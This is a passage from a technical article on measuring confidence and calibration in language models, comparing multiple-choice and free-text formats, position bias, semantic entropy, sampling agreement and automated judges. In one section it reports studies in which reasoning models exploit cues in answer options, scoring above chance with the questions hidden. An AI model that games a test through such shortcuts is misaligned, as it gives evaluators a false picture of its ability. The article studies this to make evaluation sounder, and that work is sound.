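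This account is idealised, because real models also respond to the letters, the positions and the other options. The closest practical equivalent is cloze scoring, where the prompt contains only the question and the researcher compares the probabilities of the option texts as continuations. Chandak and colleagues tested it with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard competition problems from the MATH dataset. They checked whether the model got the same problems right under cloze scoring as when it wrote its own answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, cloze scoring reached 0.07 and ordinary multiple choice reached 0.26. Cloze scoring may do better on simple facts, because competition problems need working out and the method leaves no room for that.

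### Chance, elimination and position

When $k$ probabilities add up to one, the largest is at least $1/k$. Normalised confidence in the chosen option is therefore at least 0.25 with four options and at least 0.10 with ten, even if the model's choice is no better than chance. Near that minimum, random error can only raise the score, as it does with people's confidence on two-choice questions. MMLU-Pro questions have four to ten options, so the minimum varies within a single test. Questions with fewer options are easier to guess correctly and also have a higher minimum confidence, so the score can appear to separate right answers from wrong ones better than it does.

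Ruling out a wrong option raises a model's confidence in the right answer without any new evidence for that answer. If the model in the example can rule out the strong rival, its confidence in the right answer rises from 0.47 to 0.20/0.25, or 0.80. Chandak and colleagues noticed something like this in written-out responses. Models typically tried to solve the question first, and if their answer was not listed, they tried again or went through the options one at a time. This made their multiple-choice responses longer than their open-ended ones.

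Removing the correct answer from the options is one way to stop a model from answering by elimination. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) replaced one option in each question with a placeholder meaning "none of the above". With $k$ options, the placeholder replaced the correct answer in one question out of $k$ and a wrong option in the rest, so it was correct as often as a random guess. DeepSeek R1 (70B), which always reasons before it answers, chose the placeholder in 58% of the cases where it was correct. In the other 42%, it failed to reject the listed answers, which were all wrong. It rarely chose the placeholder when a correct option was available, so it did not favor the placeholder in general.

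The order of the options also matters. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, made D the right answer to every question and then swapped options A and B, moving each letter together with its text. On a set of grade-school science questions, swapping these two wrong options changed GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy by 14.8 percentage points. On Chinese questions about maternity and infant care, the first option drew 41% of the model's wrong choices when it was A and 83% when it was B. Neither a simple preference for the first place nor one for B explains this, because the first option's share differed between the two orders, and B drew only 33% of the wrong choices when it was second.

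The position of the right answer affects newer models' accuracy less. For *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the MMLU questions four times, with the right answer always at A, then B, then C, then D. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest of the four accuracies, in percentage points. "Examples" means the prompt also contained five solved questions.

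| Model | Letter only | Letter only, examples | Reasoning first | Reasoning first, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Having a model reason before it answers usually shrinks the gap, though not for GPT-5.2 when the prompt includes examples. Examples can widen the gap considerably, perhaps because in them some letters are correct more often than others. The gap is larger outside English. GPT-5.2's gap on Chinese questions was 20.8 points, even when it reasoned first. Li and colleagues (2026) describe models with a dedicated thinking mode as almost unaffected, based on tests of two DeepSeek models.

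Accuracy gaps understate what position does to confidence. If moving the right answer from A to C lowers its probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still picks it and accuracy registers nothing. Averaging the probabilities over several orders reduces the problem. Another approach is to measure the preference separately and subtract it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) does this when it scores a fixed set of possible replies, because shorter labels otherwise get higher probabilities:

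$$s(o) = \log P(o \mid \text{prompt}) - \log P(o \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

The neutral prompt leaves out the question. The same subtraction could remove a bias toward one answer letter, if that bias is constant across questions.

### Cues in the options

In the Bayesian version of the example, a cue is anything that makes $P(L \mid a, x)$ differ between options. A classifier that never sees the question can use only these cues. Chandak and colleagues trained such a classifier, and it found the right option 39% of the time on MMLU, where chance is 25%. It reached 61% on a replica of MMLU in which a language model had written both the questions and the options. Machine-written distractors seem easier to tell from correct answers, which is a problem because researchers now routinely use them to turn open questions into multiple-choice ones.

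A model doesn't need special training to pick up such cues. When Raman and colleagues hid the questions and asked models to choose an answer, Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above chance. Models that always reason before answering beat the others by an average of 12.6 points, and adding the "none of the above" placeholder cut their lead to 5.3. Longer or harder lists of options did not reliably prevent models from using these cues. Reasoning models beat chance more easily on MMLU-Pro, which adds distractors meant to be difficult, than other models did on the original MMLU.

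The position of an option can also hint at the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that models writing multiple-choice questions put the right answer in some positions more often than in others, and that larger models are not reliably better at avoiding this. A tested model that favours the same positions would be both more accurate and more confident as a result. Shuffling the options removes this cue but leaves any cues in their wording.

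### The same questions with and without options

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave one day's news questions to six chatbots with web search. Five chatbots answered all 150 questions twice, once with five answer options and once without. Gemini 3 Pro did the same for 100 of the questions, for a total of 850 pairs of answers. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70.2% to 71.1% without, depending on which of three language models graded the answers. The gap ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the six.

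Guessing accounts for part of this. Raman and colleagues define a measure of exploitation, the accuracy that depends on the options beyond what random guessing would add. With $A_{MC}$ for accuracy with options and $A_{FT}$ for accuracy in free text, it can be written as

$$E = A_{MC} - \left(A_{FT} + \frac{1 - A_{FT}}{k}\right)$$

The bracketed term is the success rate of a model that guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer. That rate is about 77% for the news questions, which leaves roughly 10 points that blind guessing cannot explain.

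The six chatbots ranked in the same order with and without options. Chandak and colleagues tested 17 models and found that several changed rank when the options were removed from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and that accuracy fell by more than 20 points. The two results are compatible because the six chatbots scored between 69% and 96% on the main news test, and only a large format effect would reorder models that far apart.

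For confidence, results on individual questions matter more than rankings. In the MATH comparison, when multiple choice and open answers disagreed, the model was right only with the options 85% of the time. Chandak and colleagues also showed the model one option at a time, asked whether that option was correct, and counted a problem as solved only if the model judged every option correctly. This gave almost the same accuracy as open answers, about 50% compared with 52%. Yet agreement on which problems the model could solve was only 0.43, so two formats can give similar average accuracy even when the model answers different questions correctly in each.

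Li and colleagues (2024) scored answers to 100 of the maternity questions as right or wrong in each format, then correlated the scores across formats. The correlations were 0.39 for GPT-4, 0.70 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.33 for ChatGLM-6B. Right-or-wrong scores can't correlate perfectly when one format is easier, so these figures somewhat overstate the disagreement.

A compressed model can sometimes pick the right answer from a list when it can no longer give that answer in free text. Wen and colleagues compressed a model by pruning, which here meant deleting half of its weights. Of the questions that the intact model had answered correctly in both formats, the pruned model could answer 12% only from a list in English, 34% in Russian, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

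The right answer had usually dropped only slightly in the model's ranking. Its first token had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of about 152,000, so two or three other tokens typically ranked above it. When Wen and colleagues drew ten samples per question, the right answer appeared for 56.3% of questions, compared with 57.0% before pruning. As in the worked example, the answer that wins in free text isn't on the list. Distractors spelled much like the right answer made almost no difference. A harder test would list the answers that now rank above the right one, since the arithmetic suggests these would lower the model's confidence in it most.

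The gap can be far larger. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o who wrote each of 9,108 academic papers. For papers with at most two citations, the model named almost none of the authors correctly. When asked to choose among four complete author lists for the same papers, it scored 79% after a correction for chance. The researchers conclude that the model has mostly stored the information but fails to retrieve it.

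That may give the model too much credit, because a model that associates an author with a subject could pick the likeliest team without having any record of the paper. Zhong and colleagues tried two harder kinds of distractor. When the false lists shared all but one of the true authors, the result was essentially unchanged, which counts against this explanation. When the false lists replaced the first author with one of that author's real collaborators, accuracy fell, as one would expect if the model relied partly on association, but stayed well above chance.

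Raman and colleagues reported the largest gains in a broad comparison, testing 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they reasoned and answered without any. One harmless explanation is that a model works out a slightly wrong answer and then picks the nearest option. This happened in about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right only with options. Strict grading of free-text answers may explain some of the rest. The researchers used a grading program that marked a number with too many digits as wrong if the extra digits were incorrect.

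Multiple-choice accuracy remained a good guide to open-ended accuracy as long as the model finished reasoning before it saw the options and then had to reply with a single letter. This test doesn't work for most reasoning models because they start reasoning again as soon as the options appear, but the Qwen3 models allow reasoning to be switched off for the second step. Even after a correction for what they could guess from the options alone, the Qwen3 models gained more from seeing the options before reasoning than any of the non-reasoning models did.

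### Distractors and calibration

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) tests how distractors (wrong answer options) affect stated confidence by comparing nine models on three datasets, with and without options. A language model wrote three distractors for each question, instructed to make them plausible and as specific as the right answer. The instructions include Lyon, Marseille and Bordeaux as examples for a question about the capital of France. The expected calibration error (ECE) mostly fell when the options were present, but it rose for GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

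Options can lower the ECE simply by raising accuracy. A model with 90% confidence in every answer has an ECE of 0.50 if it is right on 40% of open questions, and 0.15 if options raise its accuracy to 75%. For a strong model, higher accuracy can instead raise the ECE. If its confidence stays at 90% while its accuracy goes from 88% to 97%, its ECE rises from 0.02 to 0.07. This could be why the ECE rose for the two GPT-4 models on TriviaQA, where strong models already do well without options.

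Li and colleagues (2024) found the opposite pattern for a confidence score based on token probabilities. On the maternity questions, GPT-3.5-turbo had an ECE of 0.426 in multiple choice, 0.304 in long-form answers and 0.276 on true/false questions. Several features of the design make the multiple-choice figure hard to interpret:

- The right answer apparently always came last. In the earlier experiment with the right answer in that position, the model got only 20% of these questions right, which is worse than guessing.
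- The ECE used 100 bins for at most a few hundred questions. Many bins would have held only a handful of answers, which inflates the error.
- The confidence formula normalises over the distinct answers that the model gave when asked repeatedly. A model that gives the same letter every time therefore gets a confidence of 1, however low that letter's probability was.

The number of options had no consistent effect on ECE in their data. Going from four options to two lowered it from 0.492 to 0.280 on the science questions but raised it from 0.317 to 0.427 on a set of Chinese exam questions.

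A list of alternatives can also serve as a correction. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, start from the observation that a model may accept almost any claim about a subject it knows little about. For example, it might give 60% to the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980, and also 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Their method has the model answer an open question, generate its own distractors and rate every answer separately. If $f(c)$ is the confidence in claim $c$, the corrected confidence in the original answer $c_0$ is

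$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\bigl(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c} w(c)\, f(c)\bigr)}$$

The weights $w(c)$ discount distractors that repeat one another or do not contradict the answer. With only the two birth years, the correction lowers a confidence of 60% to 50%. Sieck and colleagues rescaled people's separate judgments similarly. The denominator in this correction can't fall below one, so the correction cannot raise confidence, whereas normalising over a multiple-choice list raised it from 0.20 to 0.67.

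In a trial with 1,000 TriviaQA questions and ten candidate answers for each, the model's total confidence across the candidates was higher on average for questions it got wrong. Compared with the best alternative, the full method reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA and 0.092 on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions. Some of that improvement may come from sampling agreement, which the full method also averages in.

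In the same trial, Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared the candidate the model was most likely to generate with the one it rated most likely to be correct. The two matched for only 592 of the 1,000 questions. They would have matched every time if confidence over a list simply rescaled free-text probability, as the worked example assumes.

### What a closed list secures

Researchers who study calibration still have good reasons to use multiple choice. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), which examines calibration across languages, notes that the format makes it clear whether an answer is correct and gives confidence a definite meaning, the probability of the selected option. Automatic graders often disagree about open-ended answers, and the choice of grader can reverse a conclusion.

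The difficulty of grading free-form answers is a weaker reason to use multiple choice than it once was. In the news experiment, all three graders agreed on 94.7% of answers, and switching graders changed accuracy by less than one point, while switching question formats changed it by about 16. On MATH, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that compared answers with a reference agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based grader. But multiple choice can still include questions that don't work without options. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions they took from multiple-choice benchmarks because, without options, the questions were too vague or had several correct answers. The remaining questions were disproportionately about science and engineering.

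A stronger argument for listing the options is that confidence can be calculated exactly. One pass through the model gives the probability of every option, so researchers can calculate confidence and entropy without sampling repeatedly or judging whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) adds that the letter whose probability researchers measure is also the token that states the model's choice. In a longer answer, filler words and differences in length change the average token probability without affecting whether the answer is correct.

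The researcher gets an exact probability for one list in one order. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that multiple choice reliably measures performance on multiple-choice tests, and some real tasks have that form. For example, a model that sends each customer complaint to one of five departments always chooses from a fixed list, so its probabilities over those five options are the ones that need to be calibrated.

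## How uncertainty is measured in free-text answers

When a question has no list of options, the possible answers are all the strings the model could write. Testoni and Calixto (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap*, a study of clinical questions, that the number of these strings grows exponentially with length, so nobody can add up their probabilities one by one. Free-text measures instead use the token probabilities within one answer or the variation among a few sampled answers.

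### Likelihood, length and the least certain token

The product of an answer's token probabilities is called its sequence likelihood, and the version corrected for length is the length-normalised likelihood. In logarithms, for an answer $s$ of $N$ tokens, they are

$$\log P(s \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid x, s_{<i}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})$$

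Suppose a model begins its answer about Australia's capital with "Canberra" 55% of the time and with "The" 35% of the time. After "The", it continues with "capital of Australia is Canberra" at probabilities of 0.95, 0.98, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90, counting each word as a token. The one-word answer has a likelihood of 0.55 and the sentence 0.28. After length normalisation, the one-word answer still scores 0.55, but the sentence scores 0.81. The two formulas rank the answers differently, although both answers name the same city. The lowest probability in the sentence, 0.35, reflects a choice of phrasing, and only the last, 0.90, reflects the model's uncertainty about the city.

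Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty* that normalising for length amounts to assuming that long answers are, on average, no more uncertain than short ones. They think this holds for some tasks but not for trivia questions with short reference answers, where longer answers may well be more uncertain.

Another approach looks at the whole distribution at each step rather than at the token the model picked. The entropy at step $t$, taken over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and its maximum over the answer are

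$$h_t = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid x, s_{<t}) \log P(v \mid x, s_{<t}), \qquad H_{\max} = \max_t h_t$$

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023), an early method for detecting fabricated statements, used both the average and the maximum token entropy in a sentence. An average can hide a single doubtful word. If 19 tokens in a 20-token answer each have an entropy of 0.1 bits and the other, perhaps a date, has 2 bits, the mean is 0.195 bits. An answer with 0.2 bits at every token has a slightly higher mean, but its maximum is 0.2 bits instead of 2.

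Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, tested whether anything beyond the mean matters. They removed the difference in mean entropy between fabricated and faithful answers, and found that the shape of the distribution still helped to tell them apart. Their score combines the mean $\bar h$ with the maximum:

$$\mathrm{CES} = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\,\hat F_0(h_{\max})}$$

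Here $\hat F_0(z)$ is the share of tokens in known-good answers whose entropy is at most $z$. Across eight question-answering datasets and ten models, the score beat the other measures that need only token probabilities from a single answer. It did about as well as methods that sample several answers.

The maximum token entropy also depends on answer length. Villani and colleagues assume that the token entropies of a good answer are independent draws from one distribution. If so, the chance that no token lands in the top 5% of that distribution is $0.95^m$ for an answer of $m$ tokens, which is 77% for five tokens and 8% for fifty. A good long answer will therefore usually contain at least one token with unusually high entropy.

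### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to remove the effect of wording. Their method samples several answers to a question and passes them in pairs, together with the question, to a smaller model trained to recognise when one statement implies another. Two answers go into the same group $c$ only if each implies the other. The probability of a meaning is the total probability of its wordings, and semantic entropy is the entropy of the meanings:

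$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x)$$

Many studies estimate $P(c \mid x)$ more simply as the share of sampled answers that fall in the group. Here are ten invented samples for the question about Australia's capital.

| Sampled answer | Count | Share as a string | Share as a meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 0.4 | 0.7 (all three wordings) |
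| The capital is Canberra | 2 | 0.2 | |
| Canberra, in the ACT | 1 | 0.1 | |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Entropy** | | 2.12 bits | 1.16 bits |

If the five strings had named five different cities, the entropy would have stayed at 2.12 bits after grouping. Entropy over strings is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish a model that words the answer "Canberra" in several ways from one whose answers name different cities.

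The entropy depends on how the answers are grouped. "Canberra, in the ACT" implies "Canberra", but "Canberra" does not strictly imply the longer answer, because it doesn't name the territory. A strict judge would put the longer answer in its own group, and the entropy would rise to 1.57 bits. Kuhn and colleagues checked their grouping by hand on 300 generated answers. It was 92.7% accurate on trivia questions and 95.5% accurate on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. Longer answers that overlap only in part would presumably be harder to group.

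The scale of entropy also depends on the format. Entropy can reach 3.32 bits with ten free-text samples but only 2 bits with four options, so a cut-off chosen for one format does not have a fixed meaning in the other. The term "semantic entropy" can also mislead. Testoni and Calixto report it for long written answers, but their prompts show four options, and they group the answers by the letter chosen. Their calculation measures uncertainty over a fixed list of options and does not require judging whether answers mean the same thing.

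### Removing the options from audio benchmarks

Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, compared many of these measures with and without answer options. They used four open-weight models that accept sound recordings as well as text, and scored each measure by how well it separated wrong answers from right ones (AUROC). The multiple-choice part covered five benchmarks, with the correct answer placed once in every position. Position affected accuracy on AQUA-Bench, which includes questions that cannot be answered from the recording. Audio Flamingo 3 was right 19.7% of the time when the correct answer was E, compared with 54.5% across positions A to D.

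When questions included answer options, the simplest measures did best. The probability of the most likely first token had a mean AUROC of 0.740 and the entropy of the first-token distribution had 0.735, compared with 0.708 for entropy over ten sampled answers. Models were prompted to begin with the option letter, so ten samples could only approximate the first-token distribution.

For the open-ended part, Grace and Wang left out SAKURA, a benchmark of one-step and multi-step reasoning, because many of its questions depend on the answer options. They also dropped unsuitable questions from the other four benchmarks, including 1,181 of the 5,000 in MMSU, a test of spoken-language understanding. A small language model graded the free-text answers against reference answers.

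Mean accuracy fell from 57.6% to 36.6%. Semantic entropy now had the highest mean AUROC at 0.697, followed by maximum token entropy at 0.694. The share of samples that meant the same as the model's greedy answer, which it writes by always choosing the most likely token, came third at 0.693. These gaps are tiny, and the two measures based on meaning came first in only 6 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

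The multiple-choice means cover five benchmarks, and the open-ended means cover four of them. On the four shared benchmarks, the multiple-choice score is 0.744 for the measure based on the most likely first token and 0.714 for sampling entropy, so the extra benchmark makes little difference. Averages over the four models vary more from one benchmark to another. In the table, "semantic entropy" is the entropy over sampled letters for multiple-choice questions and over groups of answers with the same meaning for open-ended questions.

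| Benchmark | Accuracy, with → without options | First-token entropy, AUROC | Semantic entropy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQUA-Bench | 49.9% → 59.4% | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.64 → 0.73 |
| MMAU | 69.6% → 29.3% | 0.82 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.67 |
| MMAR | 53.9% → 28.2% | 0.70 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.71 |
| MMSU | 57.1% → 29.5% | 0.78 → 0.66 | 0.75 → 0.68 |
| **Mean** | 57.6% → 36.6% | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 |

First-token entropy uses the same formula in both formats, but it reflects the choice of a letter when options are given and the choice of an opening word when they are not. It performed worse without options on three of the four benchmarks. Semantic entropy's average performance stayed stable because rises on two benchmarks offset falls on the other two. The larger rise, on AQUA-Bench, comes mostly from one model, Phi-4-multimodal, whose sampling entropy was at chance with options (0.504) and reached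 0.759 without them.

Accuracy on AQUA-Bench rose as well. Grace and Wang suggest that models decline questions more easily in free text because there are no distracting option labels. But they kept only some of the benchmark's question types and added a hint about declining to the mismatched questions, so the two accuracy figures are for slightly different tasks. On the other three benchmarks, mean accuracy fell from 60.2% to 29.0%. The multiple-choice averages also appear to include questions that Grace and Wang later dropped, so the question sets being compared are similar but not identical.

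Asking the models to check their own answers worked poorly in both formats. Grace and Wang used a second prompt to ask whether the audio supported the answer, and the probability of a "yes" had a mean AUROC of 0.596 with options and 0.549 without. They also showed models their own uncertainty scores and let them revise their answers, which lowered accuracy by 10.4 to 12.3 percentage points.

A further experiment kept the options and removed either the question or the recording. Without the question, accuracy over all five benchmarks fell only from 57.7% to 54.2%, and the AUROC of the most likely first token fell by 0.010. If the options include "a dog barking" and "a car horn", a model given a recording of a bark hardly needs the question. Without the recording, accuracy fell by 17.8 points and the AUROC by 0.108. Uncertainty rose, as it should, but it predicted less accurately which answers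 were wrong.

In these multiple-choice tests, confidence depended far more on the match between the recording and the options than on the question. Free-text confidence can't work that way, because a model given neither a question nor a list of options has nothing to answer. Grace and Wang did not run the removals in the free-text format, so how much free-text uncertainty depends on the recording is unknown.

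### Several correct answers

Grouping answers by meaning handles paraphrases, but not questions with more than one right answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* illustrates this with two questions about headache drugs. A model answers each question 20 times and is right 18 times. When the question is what the active ingredient in Tylenol is, all 18 right answers are acetaminophen, so sampling agreement is 0.9. When the question is to name any over-the-counter headache drug, 6 of the right answers are acetaminophen and 12 are ibuprofen. Agreement for acetaminophen falls to 0.3, even though the model is right just as often.

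The MACE benchmark tests how the number of correct answers to a question affects measures of uncertainty. It has 12,000 factual questions in six domains, with one, two, four or six correct answers each. Questions in a domain share a template, such as "name one person who received this award between these years", and widening the range of years adds correct answers. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, because there were more ways to be right, while its sampling agreement fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. Agreement therefore overestimated accuracy by about three points on the one-answer questions and underestimated it by about 26 points on the six-answer ones.

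Stated confidence fell only slightly, from 94.8% to 92.3%, but it was far too high throughout. The probability the model gave to "true" when asked to verify its answer also changed fairly little, from 79.2% to 75.4%. Verification concerns one proposed answer, so it matters less whether other answers are also right.

When the number of correct answers to a question rose from one to six, sampling agreement fell by 0.154 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but by only 0.056 in the 8-billion-parameter one. The researchers found that larger models spread their answers over more distinct candidates, which they think explains the steeper drop. Low agreement on such questions can therefore be a sign that a model knows several correct answers. Sampling agreement also discriminated less well when questions with different numbers of correct answers were mixed. Its AUROC fell from 0.80 on one-answer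 questions to 0.75 on the full mixture.

To fix this, the researchers add up the sequence likelihoods of the sampled answers instead of scoring only one. This method had an AUROC of 0.77 on the full mixture and matched the best existing methods on one-answer questions. However, the total no longer measures confidence in a particular answer. A model split between ibuprofen and acetaminophen can get the same total as one split between Canberra and Sydney.

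A multiple-choice version would normally list only one of the two correct drugs, alongside three wrong ones. Dividing each option's probability by the total for the listed options would then discard the other correct drug's share. As a result, the format alone could make confidence on the same question low in free text and high in multiple choice.

### What repeated sampling estimates

If 40 of 50 sampled answers mean the same thing, the resulting 0.8 is an estimate of some property of the model. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, define that property. Let $\pi_{q,k}$ be the probability that the model's answer to question $q$ has meaning $k$. The target is the probability of the likeliest meaning:

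$$c_q^\star = \max_k \pi_{q,k}$$

$c_q^\star$ measures how much a model's answers agree with each other, not whether they are correct. A model that answers "Sydney" every time has $c_q^\star = 1$, even if that answer is wrong. The proposed measure, Sem-ECE, is the ordinary expected calibration error with an estimate of $c_q^\star$ as the confidence, so it shows how far a model's agreement with itself departs from its accuracy.

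The share of samples that give the most common answer overestimates, on average, the probability of the model's most likely answer. Suppose a model answers Canberra with probability 0.6 and Sydney with probability 0.4. In ten samples, the most common answer's share averages about 0.65, because an answer that appears more often than expected by chance is also more likely to be the most common. Wang and colleagues therefore also use one batch to choose the answer and a fresh batch to measure its share. This estimate is too low on average. Sydney is chosen about 27% of the time (splitting ties evenly), and its share in the fresh batch is then around 0.4, so the overall average is about 0.55. Both errors shrink as the number of samples grows, and they hardly matter when one answer is much more likely than the others.

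The researchers drew 50 answers per question from five commercial models on three benchmarks: SimpleQA, the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, and PopQA, which asks about little-known people and things. The fresh-batch version gave a lower calibration error than the same-batch version in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but always by less than 0.02. It also gave a lower error than stated confidence in 12 of the 15. A lower error estimate isn't always more accurate. The models' answers matched each other more often than they were correct, so underestimating that agreement makes the models look better calibrated. Wang and colleagues show that on moderately close questions the fresh-batch figure can be further from the true calibration error than the same-batch one.

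A model's sampled answers can agree with each other far more often than they are correct. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6's most common answer made up an average of 83.5% of its samples but was right only 48.2% of the time. The model's stated confidence was better calibrated, with an error of 0.203 compared with about 0.35 for either version of Sem-ECE. More samples would not have closed that gap, because the model often repeated the same wrong answer.

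### When a judge replaces the answer key

Removing the answer options changes the correctness labels as well as the uncertainty scores, because researchers then use a matching rule, a similarity threshold or another language model, instead of an answer key, to decide whether an answer is correct. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* found substantial disagreement between commonly used rules.

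Random labelling errors do limited harm. Let $\alpha$ be the share of answers labelled correct that are actually wrong, and $\beta$ the share labelled wrong that are actually correct. If these errors have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, a true AUROC of $A$ becomes

$$A_{\text{observed}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, an AUROC of 0.90 becomes 0.82 and one of 0.60 becomes 0.58. The better measure loses more but still scores higher. In the audio study, the AUROC of semantic entropy on MMAU fell from 0.79 to 0.67. By the same formula, random errors could cause that whole drop only if about a fifth of the labels in each group were wrong, which seems too many for a reasonable judge. Random errors also could not produce the rises on the other two benchmarks.

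Errors in labeling answers as correct or wrong do more damage when they correlate with the uncertainty score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that such errors bias comparisons between uncertainty measures, and they identify answer length as one cause of the correlation. Sequence likelihood gives long answers low confidence, and some word-overlap rules also mark them down because the extra words do not appear in the reference answer. A long correct answer then gets both low confidence and a "wrong" label. This match improves the measure's evaluation result, although it does not reflect what the model knows.

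One study compared eight uncertainty measures under seven rules for labelling answers as correct or incorrect, using four models and four datasets. Answer length alone was competitive with the uncertainty measures when the rules used word overlap or text similarity, but ranked last when language models judged the answers. On 450 answers labelled by human annotators, the language-model judges agreed most closely with the annotators.

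Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, examined 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation. Of these, 61 used automated labels, and only 14 of those 61 checked the labels against human judgments. To see how this might affect results, they had people label answers from four small models and used the labels to rank seven uncertainty measures by AUROC. They then repeated the ranking with automated judges, which they sorted by F1 score, a summary of how well a judge identifies correct answers.

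In one of their cases, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on TriviaQA, a measure of sampling agreement ranked first against human labels, with an AUROC of 0.82, and plain entropy ranked last, with 0.67. Against labels from the poor judges, those with an F1 below 0.3, agreement dropped to an average rank of 6.3 out of 7, while entropy rose to 1.3, with an AUROC of about 0.96. Anyone relying on those judges would have chosen the measure that performed worst against human labels.

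Good judges preserved the order better but still caused distortions. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same dataset, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.92 under human labels to 0.81 under judges with an F1 above 0.7. Judges with similar F1 scores could also produce quite different rankings, because the ranking also depends on which answers they get wrong. A judge that rejects correct answers lowers a measure's AUROC most when the measure gave those answers high confidence. Each combination of model and dataset had only about 100 labelled answers, so small differences in rank mean little, though a move from last place to first is hard to dismiss as noise.

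A partial remedy is to average the verdicts of several language-model judges, as *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* recommends. Ilia and Aziz add that researchers should check whether a judge reproduces the human ranking of uncertainty measures, not only whether it labels answers accurately.

### Borrowing the answer key

*MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for a judge to mark answers right or wrong by treating multiple-choice options as free-text answers with known labels. In one question, about how climate is generally described, the options include "sand", which is wrong, and "local weather conditions", which is right. The researcher gives the model the question without the list of options and inserts each option after "Answer:", as if the model had written it. The researcher then computes token-probability measures on the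 inserted words. For agreement measures, the model answers the open question several times, and the researcher compares the inserted option with those answers.

To check their method, Liu and colleagues ranked twelve confidence measures, in two groups of six, on 926 science questions, using both their method and a conventional one. In the conventional method, GPT-4o-mini scored the model's answers and a threshold turned the scores into labels. The resulting ranking depended heavily on the threshold. Sequence likelihood, for example, ranked first in its group at a threshold of 0.9, fifth at 0.7 and third at 0.5. The new method reproduced the ranking at 0.9 except for one swap, but they acknowledge that nobody knows which threshold was right.

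The method assumes that an option that is wrong in the list is also wrong as a free-text answer. This assumption often fails when a question is vague without its options, like many of those that Chandak and colleagues discarded. The method also assumes that a measure that can reject a test-writer's wrong answers can detect the model's own mistakes, which is a different task. Few models would write "sand" in reply to the climate question, so giving it low confidence is easy, whereas a model's own mistakes are answers to which it gave enough probability to generate them.

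Liu and colleagues acknowledge that inserted options may not resemble what a model would generate, and they offer the method as a complement to the usual evaluation. They also warn that a probe trained on a model's own answers may do worse on inserted ones. The method can test only confidence, because an uncertainty score doesn't apply to a single option that could be labeled right or wrong.

*Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) samples free-text answers, groups them by meaning and presents the groups to the model as multiple-choice options. It uses the probability the model assigns to each option as the confidence in that answer. Because the distractors are answers the model actually gave, they are much harder to reject than implausible ones. The method outperformed the alternatives across several models and datasets, and remained competitive with only two additional samples. With so few samples,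 though, the right answer may not be among the options, and the model must then divide its confidence among wrong ones.

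## What confidence means after the model has reasoned

When a model reasons before it answers, the probabilities of its answer tokens depend on the reasoning it has just written. Another attempt at the same question would produce different reasoning and perhaps a different answer.

### One chain or all chains

In the earlier formula, the probability of ending at answer $a$ averages over every chain $r$:

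$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

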